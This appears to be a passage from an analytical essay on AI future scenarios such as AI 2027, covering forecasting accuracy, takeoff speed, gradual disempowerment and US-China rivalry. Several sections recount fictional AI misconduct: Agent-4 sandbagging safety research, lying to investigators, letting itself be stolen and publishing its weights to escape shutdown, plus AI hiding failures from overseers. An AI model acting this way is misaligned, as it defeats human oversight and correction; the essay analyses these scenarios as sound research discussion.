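Kokotajlo believes that he and people like him know more than others. He told Sun that dozens of people could have written *What 2026 looks like* just as accurately, but they were busy building AI, making it safe or doing research. On this view, scenario authors hold views typical of insiders and differ from other insiders mainly in having time to write them down.

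The tournament provides a partial check, because 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared forecasts with results on four AI tests. Both groups underestimated progress, but the specialists did so by much less. On average, the specialists had given a 24.6% probability to the progress that occurred, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The specialists had given an 8.6% probability to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

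The results for climate technology make it harder to credit specialist knowledge for the specialists' better forecasts about AI. Specialists expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The specialists were also further off on the price of green hydrogen. For both AI and climate technology, they expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which was right for AI and wrong for climate. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

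Forecasters' accuracy on these short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. Three years of results therefore give little reason to prefer 3% to 0.38%, or the reverse.

*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) found that the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, held up, including the size of the largest training run in 2024, while most of the political and cultural ones did not. The endings of *AI 2027* depend heavily on politics, such as how a committee votes and whether two governments trust the same machines. Kokotajlo and his coauthors asked policy researchers and congressional staff about such matters, but he said that nobody knew and that they went with a best guess. An earlier draft assumed that a California AI safety bill would become law, but the governor vetoed it. Readers could reasonably trust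 the scenario's two-year forecasts of AI capabilities more than its forecasts of how presidents will respond.

Participants in the tournament had money at stake and four months to talk, yet neither side changed the other's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, particularly about distant events, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was. An author who makes the same mistake could write an extreme ending while believing that most informed people expect it.

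The same explanation may apply to the other side. One superforecaster who took part recalled that many of the others dismissed recent AI progress as another round of hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. They had seen decades of exaggerated claims about AI and underestimated it this time.

### How much agreement is worth

Agreement between authors matters most when readers can't check the reasoning and have to rely on the authors' judgement. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, and each expert is three times as likely to endorse it if it is true as if it is false. If three experts reach the same conclusion independently, the reader's probability should rise to 75%. If the second and third adopt the first one's conclusion, it should rise only to 25%.

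The best-known scenario writers fall between these two cases. Four of the six people who wrote *AI 2040* had also written *AI 2027*. Larsen worked at MIRI, where Harms still works. A few large donors, above all Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), pay for much of the research on AI safety. Effective altruism, a charitable movement, has long treated AI as a major risk, and 42% of the specialists in the tournament had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

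The same influence can affect surveys. The tournament gave its participants a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%. Before the February 2026 survey, its organisers circulated essays, some of which argued for more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power. 73% of respondents wanted more resources for this work. A critic complained that the organisers had invited people who already agreed and given them the essays, then presented the result as a consensus of leaders. An organiser replied that many respondents had probably answered before reading the essays, and that respondents disagreed widely on other questions. Both may be right, but the 73% figure can't be treated as the result of 43 independent judgements.

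Comments from more than 100 people probably removed many mistakes from *AI 2027*, but those people didn't necessarily endorse its ending. A reviewer who corrects a figure for computing power may think the rest of the story is nonsense.

Shared funding doesn't determine what people conclude, either. Coefficient Giving has also paid for much of the work of the Forecasting Research Institute, which published the superforecasters' very low estimates. Superforecasters share habits too, and often start from how frequently similar events have happened. That works well for elections and coups, but it may mislead all of them at once about a technology with no close precedent.

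Agreement is better evidence when it comes from people who usually disagree. LEAP's superforecasters gave a 70% chance to an AI disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, and its experts gave it 62%. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure.

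## Fast takeoff and the single decisive moment

AI 2027, the best-known AI scenario, includes both a fast takeoff and a committee vote that decides how the story ends, so readers can easily treat the two as one idea. Kokotajlo and his co-authors give an argument for the fast takeoff that readers can check for themselves, but they offer much less support for the vote.

### Two separate features

Takeoff speed is measured as a length of time, such as the nine months from the first superhuman programmer to superintelligence in the race ending of *AI 2027*. An event in a story is a decisive moment if changing it, while keeping everything before it the same, would permanently change the long-run outcome.

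Stories exist with every combination of the two:

| | One decisive moment | No single decisive moment |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | *AI 2027*: a committee vote | *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*: a series of turning points |
| Slow takeoff | *What failure looks like*, part 2: a chain of failures in a crisis | "Production Web": automated industry gradually uses up what people need to live |

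*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* makes a good comparison because it keeps the timetable of *AI 2027*. Researchers again write a memo about Agent-4, a whistleblower again leaks it in October 2027, and this time the President orders OpenBrain to shut the system down. But Agent-4 has expected this and helps run OpenBrain's security, so when Chinese hackers next try to steal a model, it lets them take a copy of itself. Shutting down Agent-4 lets people keep control in *AI 2027*, but here the shutdown, in late October, has little effect. In early November Agent-4 publishes its own weights online and offers its services to the leaders of several dozen countries.

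A fast takeoff makes a decisive moment more likely because people have less time to correct a mistake. A committee that meets monthly has nine chances to change its mind in nine months and 120 in ten years. But speed can also make a choice matter less. If an AI acquires bad goals in training and nobody can find or change them afterwards, how anyone votes during the takeoff makes no difference.

### What the committee knows

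The government sets up the Oversight Committee after the leak and fills it with company leaders and several officials. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off when employees protest.

The worried researchers have three kinds of evidence. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research. Noise should make an AI worse, so Agent-4 may have been doing that research badly on purpose. Detectors that read its internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. Finally, they have deliberately built misaligned AIs and found that OpenBrain's methods can't reliably detect or fix them.

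None of this proves that OpenBrain has a hostile system. The detectors give false alarms, and the experiments with deliberately misaligned AIs show only that OpenBrain would probably miss one. Those who want to continue add that DeepCent is two months behind, and that holding China back would take military strikes or a last-minute treaty. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

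The committee has the same evidence in both endings. If it votes to slow down, researchers take frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolate them and ask each one the same questions about its work. The copies tell contradictory lies, which *AI 2027* treats as the proof that gets Agent-4 shut down. If the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 until the warning signs disappear, though the problem remains. The committee therefore gets proof only if it votes to slow down without it. This is a strong argument for pausing on incomplete evidence, and it doesn't depend on the rest of the plot.

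It is harder to believe that the vote would settle everything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have a 40% chance of keeping control if the committee slows down and a 15% chance if it doesn't. The vote would then be one of the most important in history, but if slowing down never makes things worse, it would change the outcome in only 25% of cases. A story that gives each choice a single ending can't show this, and makes a 25-point difference in probability look like the difference between certain survival and certain death.

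Other moments in the plot could also be called decisive. In the race ending, China offers large concessions in November in return for a pause, and the President turns them down. In the slowdown ending, the researchers still have to catch Agent-4 lying, a new training method has to work, and several powerful people who fantasise about taking over the world have to hold back. If any of these had gone differently, the ending might have changed. The vote stands out partly because the text divides there.

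Max Harms agrees with *AI 2027* that takeoff will be fast but doubts that it would include a single decisive moment. In his review for MIRI, he expects many alarms, all so ambiguous that people in power learn to ignore them. He also thinks Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027* online, noticed that a committee might shut it down, and escaped as a precaution.

### The case for a fast takeoff

To forecast the takeoff, the *AI 2027* team estimated how long each stage would take human researchers working without AI help or extra computing power. They then estimated how much AI would speed up the work at each milestone. Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, collected their median estimates in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). Dividing the human time by the speed-up gives a rough length for each stage:

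| Stage | Years for humans alone | AI speed-up, start to end | Months at starting speed | Months at final speed | Months in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 | 5 to 25 times | 8.2 | 1.6 | 5 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 times | 9.1 | 0.9 | 3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 times | 4.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
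| Total | 117 | | 22 | 3 | 9 |

Research gets faster during each stage, so the time it takes should fall between the estimates for the two speeds. The team therefore expects AI to do more than a century of human research in 3 to 22 months. The later stages would take humans far longer than the earlier ones, but they would take AI less time because the speed-up grows even more.

Newman objected that research can't speed up 2,000 times if any part of it stays slow. He relied on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction *f* of a job doesn't speed up, the whole job can't go more than 1/*f* times as fast, however fast the rest becomes. In the comments on his essay, he imagined 200 activities in AI research, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI is hardly better than people at ten of them, at least 1% of the work stays slow, and research can speed up at most 100 times.

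If the slow part is 1% of the work, the last stage in the table takes at least 11 months instead of one. If the slow part is 10%, that stage takes at least nine and a half years, and the takeoff is no longer fast. To reach a 2,000-fold speedup, the slow part can be at most 0.05% of the work, or about one hour in a working year.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that Newman had misunderstood the milestones. The *AI 2027* team uses "superhuman AI researcher" to mean an AI that is better than the best people at every part of AI research, including whichever part would otherwise hold up the rest. An AI that was brilliant at 190 of Newman's activities and mediocre at ten wouldn't qualify. Greenblatt compared this to copying the 1,000 best mathematicians a billion times each and running the copies at 1,000 times human speed. He argued that mathematics would surely advance more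 than 1,000 times as fast, because the copies could do every kind of work it involves. The team endorsed his reply in its round-up of reactions to *AI 2027*.

Newman largely accepted this. In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, he withdrew his claim that slow activities would limit progress once AI had reached each milestone. But he pointed out that such demanding milestones may take longer to reach. According to Greenblatt, a superhuman AI researcher would probably have to match or beat the best people at nearly everything except vision. Developers would have to build the first one without the help of another.

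Greenblatt's logic is right, but his conclusion follows from how he defines the AI, and that definition has no bearing on how soon such an AI will arrive. AI companies could spend years with systems that are superb at most research but poor at a few essential parts of it. During those years, Amdahl's law would apply as Newman said.

Limited computing power could still slow progress after the milestone, as both men recognised. An AI researcher needs chips to run experiments, and thinking faster doesn't produce more chips. *AI 2027* takes this into account. OpenBrain's 300,000 fast-thinking copies of Agent-4 are equivalent to 15 million very good researchers, yet the company's algorithms improve only 50 times as fast as they would without AI.

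Greenblatt answered that better researchers get more from the same chips. He guessed that the best person at an AI company uses computing power about ten times as well as the median employee. He extrapolated that a superintelligent researcher would be two such gaps ahead of a merely superhuman one, or 10 × 10 = 100 times better. He called this aggressive but reasonable, since he saw no sign of diminishing returns within the human range. The extrapolation is the weakest step in the case for a fast takeoff, because nobody has observed a researcher beyond that range. Newman still found the largest speed-ups hard to accept, though he admitted that his intuition might be wrong.

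### Which parts the authors believe

The fast takeoff in *AI 2027* mostly reflects sincere forecasts. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the time from full automation of coding to superintelligence was about one year, and Lifland's was about two. The story's nine months is shorter than either, but not by enough to suggest that they chose the speed to make the story exciting.

While the team was writing, Kokotajlo's median for the start of the takeoff moved from 2027 to 2028. Alexander explained on Astral Codex Ten that they kept the story in 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year, and also "because it would be annoying to change".

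The vote is more a product of storytelling. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the group wanted to write a scenario that follows events all the way through because it knew of no good ones. The group added the hopeful ending afterwards, so it needed a point where the story could split. A close vote is convenient for this because a few people changing their minds can change the outcome while the technology and the evidence stay the same.

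*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, which the same group published and helped to shape, supports this reading. It keeps the fast takeoff, which it calls highly plausible, but drops the single vote. In it, the group also says that an AI as capable and hostile as Agent-4 might well fight back. The original authors think that choices like the committee's matter, and they endorse the decision to slow down, but they have been much more willing to change the vote than the speed of the takeoff.

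The *AI 2027* team didn't have much confidence in the details of its plot either. The researcher Jan Kulveit bet the team that *AI 2027* would turn out less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, *What 2026 looks like*. Kulveit gets $100 if he is right and pays $800 if he is wrong, so the team would break even if *AI 2027* had a one-in-nine chance of matching the essay. In its own round-up, the team complained that it was "basically giving money away" at those odds.

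### How the forecast has held up

Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace overall, though results varied widely between measures. They had expected the best AI to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by the middle of the year, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted. They judged that AI was speeding up research less than in the story, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much it was helping at the start of 2025.

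At 65% of the story's pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By July 2026, the overall pace looked closer to 75%.

Their forecasts moved around a good deal in the meantime. These are Kokotajlo's, from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026):

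| When he made the forecast | Milestone | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AGI | 2027 |
| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
| Early 2026 | Companies would sooner lose all their human programmers than their AI ones | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The milestones differ, so only the general direction is meaningful. His forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. When the group published some of its later dates, including 2034 for superintelligence, the Irish Examiner's headline was *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, although the update gave no date for that.

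The return to 2027 was sudden. In August 2026, the group wrote in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that its forecasts had hardly changed and that it was somewhat more confident in them. In November, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

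Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, which put the company five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this much acceleration by November below 4%. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all office work before 2028.

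Across many measures, AI has progressed at 75% of the story's pace since early 2025, but the amount it now speeds up research is five months ahead of the story. Both can be true because the first figure measures total progress over the period and the second measures AI's current effect on the speed of research. If the acceleration continues, it should eventually show up in the other measures too.

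METR would not have been surprised, however, by any figure from 1.3 to 3. The same calculation gives an AI speed-up of only about 1.2 at the low end, no more than the figure Lifland and colleagues use for May, and 2.4 at the high end. Their change of forecast also relies more on this report than on anything else, and outsiders can't check much of it, because Anthropic had METR redact most of the evidence METR found most informative. But several simpler methods also gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, including a straight-line projection that assumes no further acceleration from automation.

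Anthropic said in a securities filing that month that it had reached its safety threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. METR was more willing to credit Anthropic's existing models.

### A different result at Google

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its own AI progress. AI was writing most of the company's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, but people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal measure of AI ability had kept rising at a steady rate, and the company attributed one new model's unusually good score to more computing power and investment.

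This is what we would expect from Newman's argument. If people have to spend half the original time guiding the work, AI can at most double the overall speed, even if it writes the code instantly.

A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, sounded less cautious. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, in an interview reported by The News International (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). The company may have changed quickly, or he may have been using the term loosely. AI can contribute a great deal to a new model without speeding up progress if improvements are also getting harder to find. The interview isn't enough to tell which of these happened, and the October report was based on measurements.

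METR and Google may both be right, since they studied different companies with different measures. Sarma and colleagues say the most relevant early sign of rapid gains is how much AI speeds up AI research, and they recommend that companies track this in a standard way. Without a common measure, nobody can tell how much of the gap between Anthropic and Google is real.

The evidence for a fast takeoff is therefore stronger than when *AI 2027* came out. AI is already speeding up AI research considerably at one leading company, as *AI 2027* predicted. This does not show that the speed-up can grow from 1.7 times to hundreds of times, and the disagreement about computing power matters most for whether it can.

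If one company progressed twice as fast as another for a year, it would gain about a year's lead at the slower company's pace, and its decisions would matter more. But a vote at that company would be decisive only if nobody could reverse it later and no other company could make it irrelevant. Judging that requires knowing how companies and governments respond to an ambiguous warning, and whether they stick to a decision to stop.

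## Gradual, muddling-through and ordinary futures

Many possible futures have neither a fast takeoff nor a single vote that settles everything. People tend to call them boring, but the word covers four different futures:

| | How AI's abilities develop | What happens to society |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | They stop improving much | People get useful tools and carry on |
| Slow adoption | They keep improving, perhaps quickly | Large changes take decades |
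| Muddling through | They may stall or improve | Harms recur, and people fix them late and only in part |
| Slow catastrophe | They improve step by step | People lose control bit by bit and never regain it |

Readers often confuse a plateau in AI capabilities with slow adoption. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think society will take decades to absorb AI. Interest in their essay arguing this surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they called the surge strange, because a weak new model is evidence for a plateau, whereas they expect slow change even if AI keeps improving fast.

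### A plateau

The plateau scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* begins with a shortage of data. AI companies have used nearly all the good text on the internet, so they train models by trial and error on tasks that software can grade. But every kind of task needs its own grader, models learn to get high grades without doing the work, and skills from one task don't transfer well to others. Meanwhile, a trade war and a looming American recession discourage investors from funding bigger data centres.

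In early 2027, a fictional company, FrontierAI, makes a last attempt with five times as much computing power as any public model has used. In one ending, the new system is only slightly better. AI shares crash and start-ups close, but tens of millions of people keep using coding assistants and research tools, and most have time to adapt.

Rising costs could also cause a plateau. Aaronson and Barak call this future "AI-Fizzle" in *Five Worlds of AI*. If each gain in reliability costs far more than the last, people remain cheaper than AI for most jobs. They compare AI in this scenario to nuclear power, which thrilled people at first but decades later had still not fulfilled most of its promise.

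A future isn't more likely just because it is less exciting. The think tank offered its plateau as a possibility, not a forecast, and so far it hasn't come true. In the story, progress has flattened by late 2026, when in fact AI was proving famous theorems. An earlier commentary, published in 2023 by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, complained that people imagine only extreme futures for AI. It then cited misleading signs that building ever larger models had stopped improving results.

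### Fast progress and slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) is meant to describe the median outcome, though it gives no probabilities. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. In their account, an advance in AI has to pass through several stages before it changes much. Narayanan illustrates this with language models in World Bank slides of the same title. A company builds a code editor around a model, then a few people use the editor to make simple apps, and only later might everyone have software tailored to them.

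Turning a model into a reliable product takes longest where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a software company, made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting diagnoses that doctors had already made. The chess program AlphaZero learned from experience in a few hours. Self-driving cars learned in much the same way but took over two decades, because every round of practice on real roads had to be safe.

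Organisations change slowly too. Electricity was slow to make American factories more productive because owners first had to rebuild them around production lines and train workers differently.

Even a popular tool can have little effect on national statistics. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The study behind these figures estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875 percentage points, which implies that workers got about a quarter more done while using AI. People use AI much more now, but the overall gain is still the share of hours multiplied by the benefit per hour. If they used it for 20% of their hours with the same benefit, productivity would rise by 5%, and if that took ten years, it would add about half a percentage point to annual growth.

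Narayanan and Kapoor have since changed their emphasis. In the 2025 guide, they wrote that AI was nowhere near improving itself, and that self-improvement wouldn't affect their argument much because the main obstacles lie outside the technology. A year later, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a research organisation that will measure progress towards self-improvement. They have already had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. They now expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but still expect people and organisations to set the pace of social change.

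In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, disputes six of the essay's claims, starting with the claim that adoption will be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor accept one important exception to slow adoption in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), which is that criminals don't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works. They see real risks for schools, hospitals and power grids, and don't expect a smooth transition by default.

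### Muddling through

The other ending of the Centre for Future Generations plateau scenario is a good example of muddling through, although the plateau ends when FrontierAI's last attempt succeeds. Within months a rival, OmniAI, releases a similar model for anyone to download, with safeguards against misuse. In December 2027 a research group removes the safeguards. OmniAI warns everyone to improve their security, but few listen, and hackers attack shops, transport firms and local governments.

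In one scenario, governments have banned the publication of the largest models by mid-2028, and NATO coordinates cyberdefence around the clock. Small firms reluctantly pay AI companies for protection against a danger that an AI company created. People get used to living with "constant vigilance", and there is neither a decisive winner nor human extinction.

The early internet went through something similar. Computer worms did billions of dollars of damage and fifteen-year-olds took down leading online shops, before better browsers, automated testing and rewards for reporting flaws improved security. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, drily reported another rise in cyber incidents in November 2026. Most came with assurances that they were not attacks and that, for instance, AI had overloaded a system or a rushed security fix had crashed it.

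Whether such harms stay manageable depends on how fast people repair the damage. Suppose hackers disable a town's hospital, bank and waterworks once a year each. The town can muddle through if each repair takes a month, but if repairs take thirteen months, each service will be attacked again before it is restored.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts this kind of decline with the usual idea of an AI catastrophe, which she calls decisive. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who holds that an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". In her accumulative alternative, smaller disruptions weaken markets, democratic institutions and public trust until a modest shock causes a collapse that society can't recover from.

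In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) summarises her main example, in which the disruptions include manipulation by AI assistants, threats to security, mass surveillance, economic instability and violations of rights. The final shock in such a story isn't decisive like the vote in *AI 2027*, because if people prevented it, the next shock could have the same result.

In Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), people may never agree that anything has gone wrong. AI that helps police reduce complaints and make citizens feel safe eventually does so by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. For a while, people notice such problems and set better targets. Then the system becomes too complex for them to correct without more AI, which has measurable targets of its own. Countries that slow down fall behind. Because looking prosperous is one of the targets, and people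 do get richer for a while, even well-informed people can reasonably disagree about whether things are going badly.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar ending without any coordinated attempt by AI to seize power. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well because they need people. Pay for labour makes up about 60% of American GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so companies have to hire people and please them. States need taxpayers, soldiers and citizens who mostly obey the law voluntarily.

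If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, companies that keep human workers lose to companies that don't, and most income no longer goes to workers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to voters. AI-driven companies can also use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to protect their jobs through politics. In the milder version of this future, people stay comfortable but control less and less. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

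Jedlička objects that Kulveit's group and Kasirzadeh describe harms that reinforce one another but nothing that would counteract them. He expects movements for and against AI, and thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause sudden social upheaval before such AI arrives. The history of nuclear power partly supports him, since Narayanan and Kapoor note that fears about local accidents led to a backlash that severely limited it in many countries.

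Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice the process and stop it. They answer that anyone who resists will lose ground to those who don't, and that the companies that benefit will gain the power to shape politics. Christiano's story also includes popular reform movements, though they are badly aimed. Both allow for opposition but assume it would fail. That assumption is the weakest part of their case, because it has to hold in every powerful country for decades.

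### Why few people tell these futures as stories

A slow catastrophe lacks most of what a plot needs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk in which no single agent causes a single defining event. A story about it therefore has no villain to catch and no clear date for its climax. The characters may also be getting richer, which gives them little reason to struggle.

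Even an author who sets out to tell a quiet story is likely to add drama. The plateau scenario includes a trade war, a stock-market crash and a company that stakes its future on one training run. Readers would probably not finish a version in which each new model was slightly less impressive than expected.

Some people who expect an ordinary future refuse to write scenarios on principle. The *AI 2027* group asked Narayanan and Kapoor what the world would look like in 2027, and they answered "pretty much like the world in 2025". When pressed about 2035 or 2045, they declined to give a concrete scenario. They think AI's social effects are much harder to predict than its abilities, and that people's choices could still lead to very different futures.

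Scenarios are easier to write for people who think technology largely determines what happens to society, because they can work out the technology first and then write the rest of the story. Someone who thinks laws, habits and institutions matter more has much less to go on, and will probably write an essay instead. This selection effect would tilt published scenarios towards fast, technology-driven futures even if readers preferred dull ones.

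### Are they really missing?

Undramatic futures are easy to find outside stories. Narayanan and Kapoor said their essay "AI as Normal Technology" quickly became the most influential thing either of them had done. In their guide to the essay, they called it and *AI 2027* the two most widely discussed frameworks for thinking about AI's future.

Forecasts and policy reports present ordinary futures as numbers. AI researchers' median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. That was 48 years earlier than in the previous survey, as Sarma and colleagues note, but it still describes a slow future in which people keep working for most of this century. The forecast has no characters or plot, so a count of stories would miss it. Including surveys and economic projections in the count might reveal more ordinary futures than dramatic ones.

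Scenarios in which AI makes little difference are hard to find. The Centre for Future Generations published a scenario in which AI progress plateaus, but none of this kind. It states that "there is no business-as-usual scenario", because even existing AI can change work and culture.

Ordinary futures can also spread for reasons unrelated to their accuracy. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. If so, comforting futures circulate more easily, as exciting ones do. Narayanan and Kapoor found that some business strategists already agreed with them but had begun to doubt themselves because of the hype. The essay reassured these strategists, which is consistent with the critic's suggestion but doesn't make the essay wrong.

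### The test of 2026

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

In May, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is a normal technology in his article *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. As Narayanan and Kapoor summarise his evidence, GDP growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. He concluded that the economy so far looked as it would with a normal general-purpose technology, though he was much more worried about AI's risks.

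Few stories about AI combined a major mathematical achievement with an otherwise ordinary economy. In a thought experiment that Kasirzadeh retells and others attribute to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, an AI told to prove the Riemann hypothesis takes over Earth's resources to build supercomputers. The real proof doesn't refute this warning, which concerns a much more powerful and independent machine. But the story leaves out the possibility that AI proves the theorem and people's working lives continue as before.

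Aaronson and Barak came closer with a scenario they named "Futurama", in which AI can prove hard theorems and people get used to it, as they did to computers winning at chess. They also expected AI to change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did and to greatly benefit the poor. They gave no dates, so average economic growth in 2026 doesn't show they were wrong.

The plateau scenario was roughly right about slow adoption but wrong about AI's abilities and about investment, which has boomed. *AI as Normal Technology* better explains this mixture. A computer can check a proof, so an AI can fail thousands of times without hurting anyone, and proving a theorem doesn't require companies to reorganise. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. However, the original essay predicted that AI would far surpass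 people at relatively few real-world intellectual tasks. A proof that had eluded mathematicians for 167 years suggests that there may be more such tasks than it predicted.

The dramatic scenarios also pass part of this test. In *AI 2027*, the upheaval begins after 2026 and inside one company, so the economic effects by the end of 2026 are limited to a stock-market boom and trouble for junior programmers. In *What 2026 looks like*, growth still hasn't sped up. Weak economic effects in 2026 are therefore evidence against predictions of rapid economic change by now, but hardly any evidence against a takeoff in 2027 or 2028.

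### A slow start can end suddenly

Good economic news doesn't rule out a slow catastrophe either. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation, then collapse before AI can do every task. The rising wages of 2026 fit the start of that curve as well as they fit normal technology. Labour's share of GDP would be a more useful sign, since it has stayed near 60% for over a century. If it fell steadily while GDP grew, the economy might be becoming less dependent on people, though the fall could also have other causes.

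The second part of Christiano's post describes a quiet period that ends abruptly. AI systems that seek influence behave well while that is the best way to get it. Eventually society depends on them so heavily that it couldn't recover if many failed at once, and the systems no longer have that reason to behave well. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack then sets off a chain of failures. Christiano adds that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would warn them. Successful muddling through could therefore make the danger harder to see.

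AI research could also speed up suddenly. Mowshowitz wrote in November 2026 that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year. Slow adoption offers little reassurance, because an AI company can use a new model for its own research as soon as the model is ready. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the results must still go through drug trials, legal requirements and adoption by offices before they change daily life. That is a good reason to expect delays as long as people control the AI, but not if they lose control.

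Narayanan and Kapoor think that if their view is wrong, it is more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly wrong. Someone who gives it a 70% chance shouldn't assume that the remaining 30% consists of slightly faster versions of the same future.

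## The contest between the United States and China, and the regions left out

Many AI scenarios hardly mention countries. None of the seven takeover stories that safety researchers compared in 2021 names one. But *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, two of the most famous works in the genre, both describe a contest between the United States and China. That framing combines three claims:

- **Only two states matter.** What other countries do won't change the outcome.
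- **The two states are rivals.** Each is trying to get ahead of the other in AI.
- **The rivalry decides the outcome.** The way the contest goes settles the long-run future.

Each claim could be true without the others. Two countries could control nearly all advanced AI and cooperate, as they eventually do in *AI 2040*. They could also be rivals whose contest has little effect, as in the Centre for Future Generations plateau scenario, where defence analysts conclude that AI won't give either side a decisive edge.

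### How the two works use the framing

| Claim | *Situational Awareness* | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Only two states matter | Others are American allies, or rogue states that might steal the technology | Others protest, or watch |
| They are rivals | China will make an enormous effort once it understands what AGI means | China nationalises its AI research and steals an American model |
| The rivalry decides the outcome | Whoever leads gains complete military dominance | Fear of China keeps a dangerous AI running |

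Aschenbrenner argues for all three in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. His main example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition with no clear advantage in numbers destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology.

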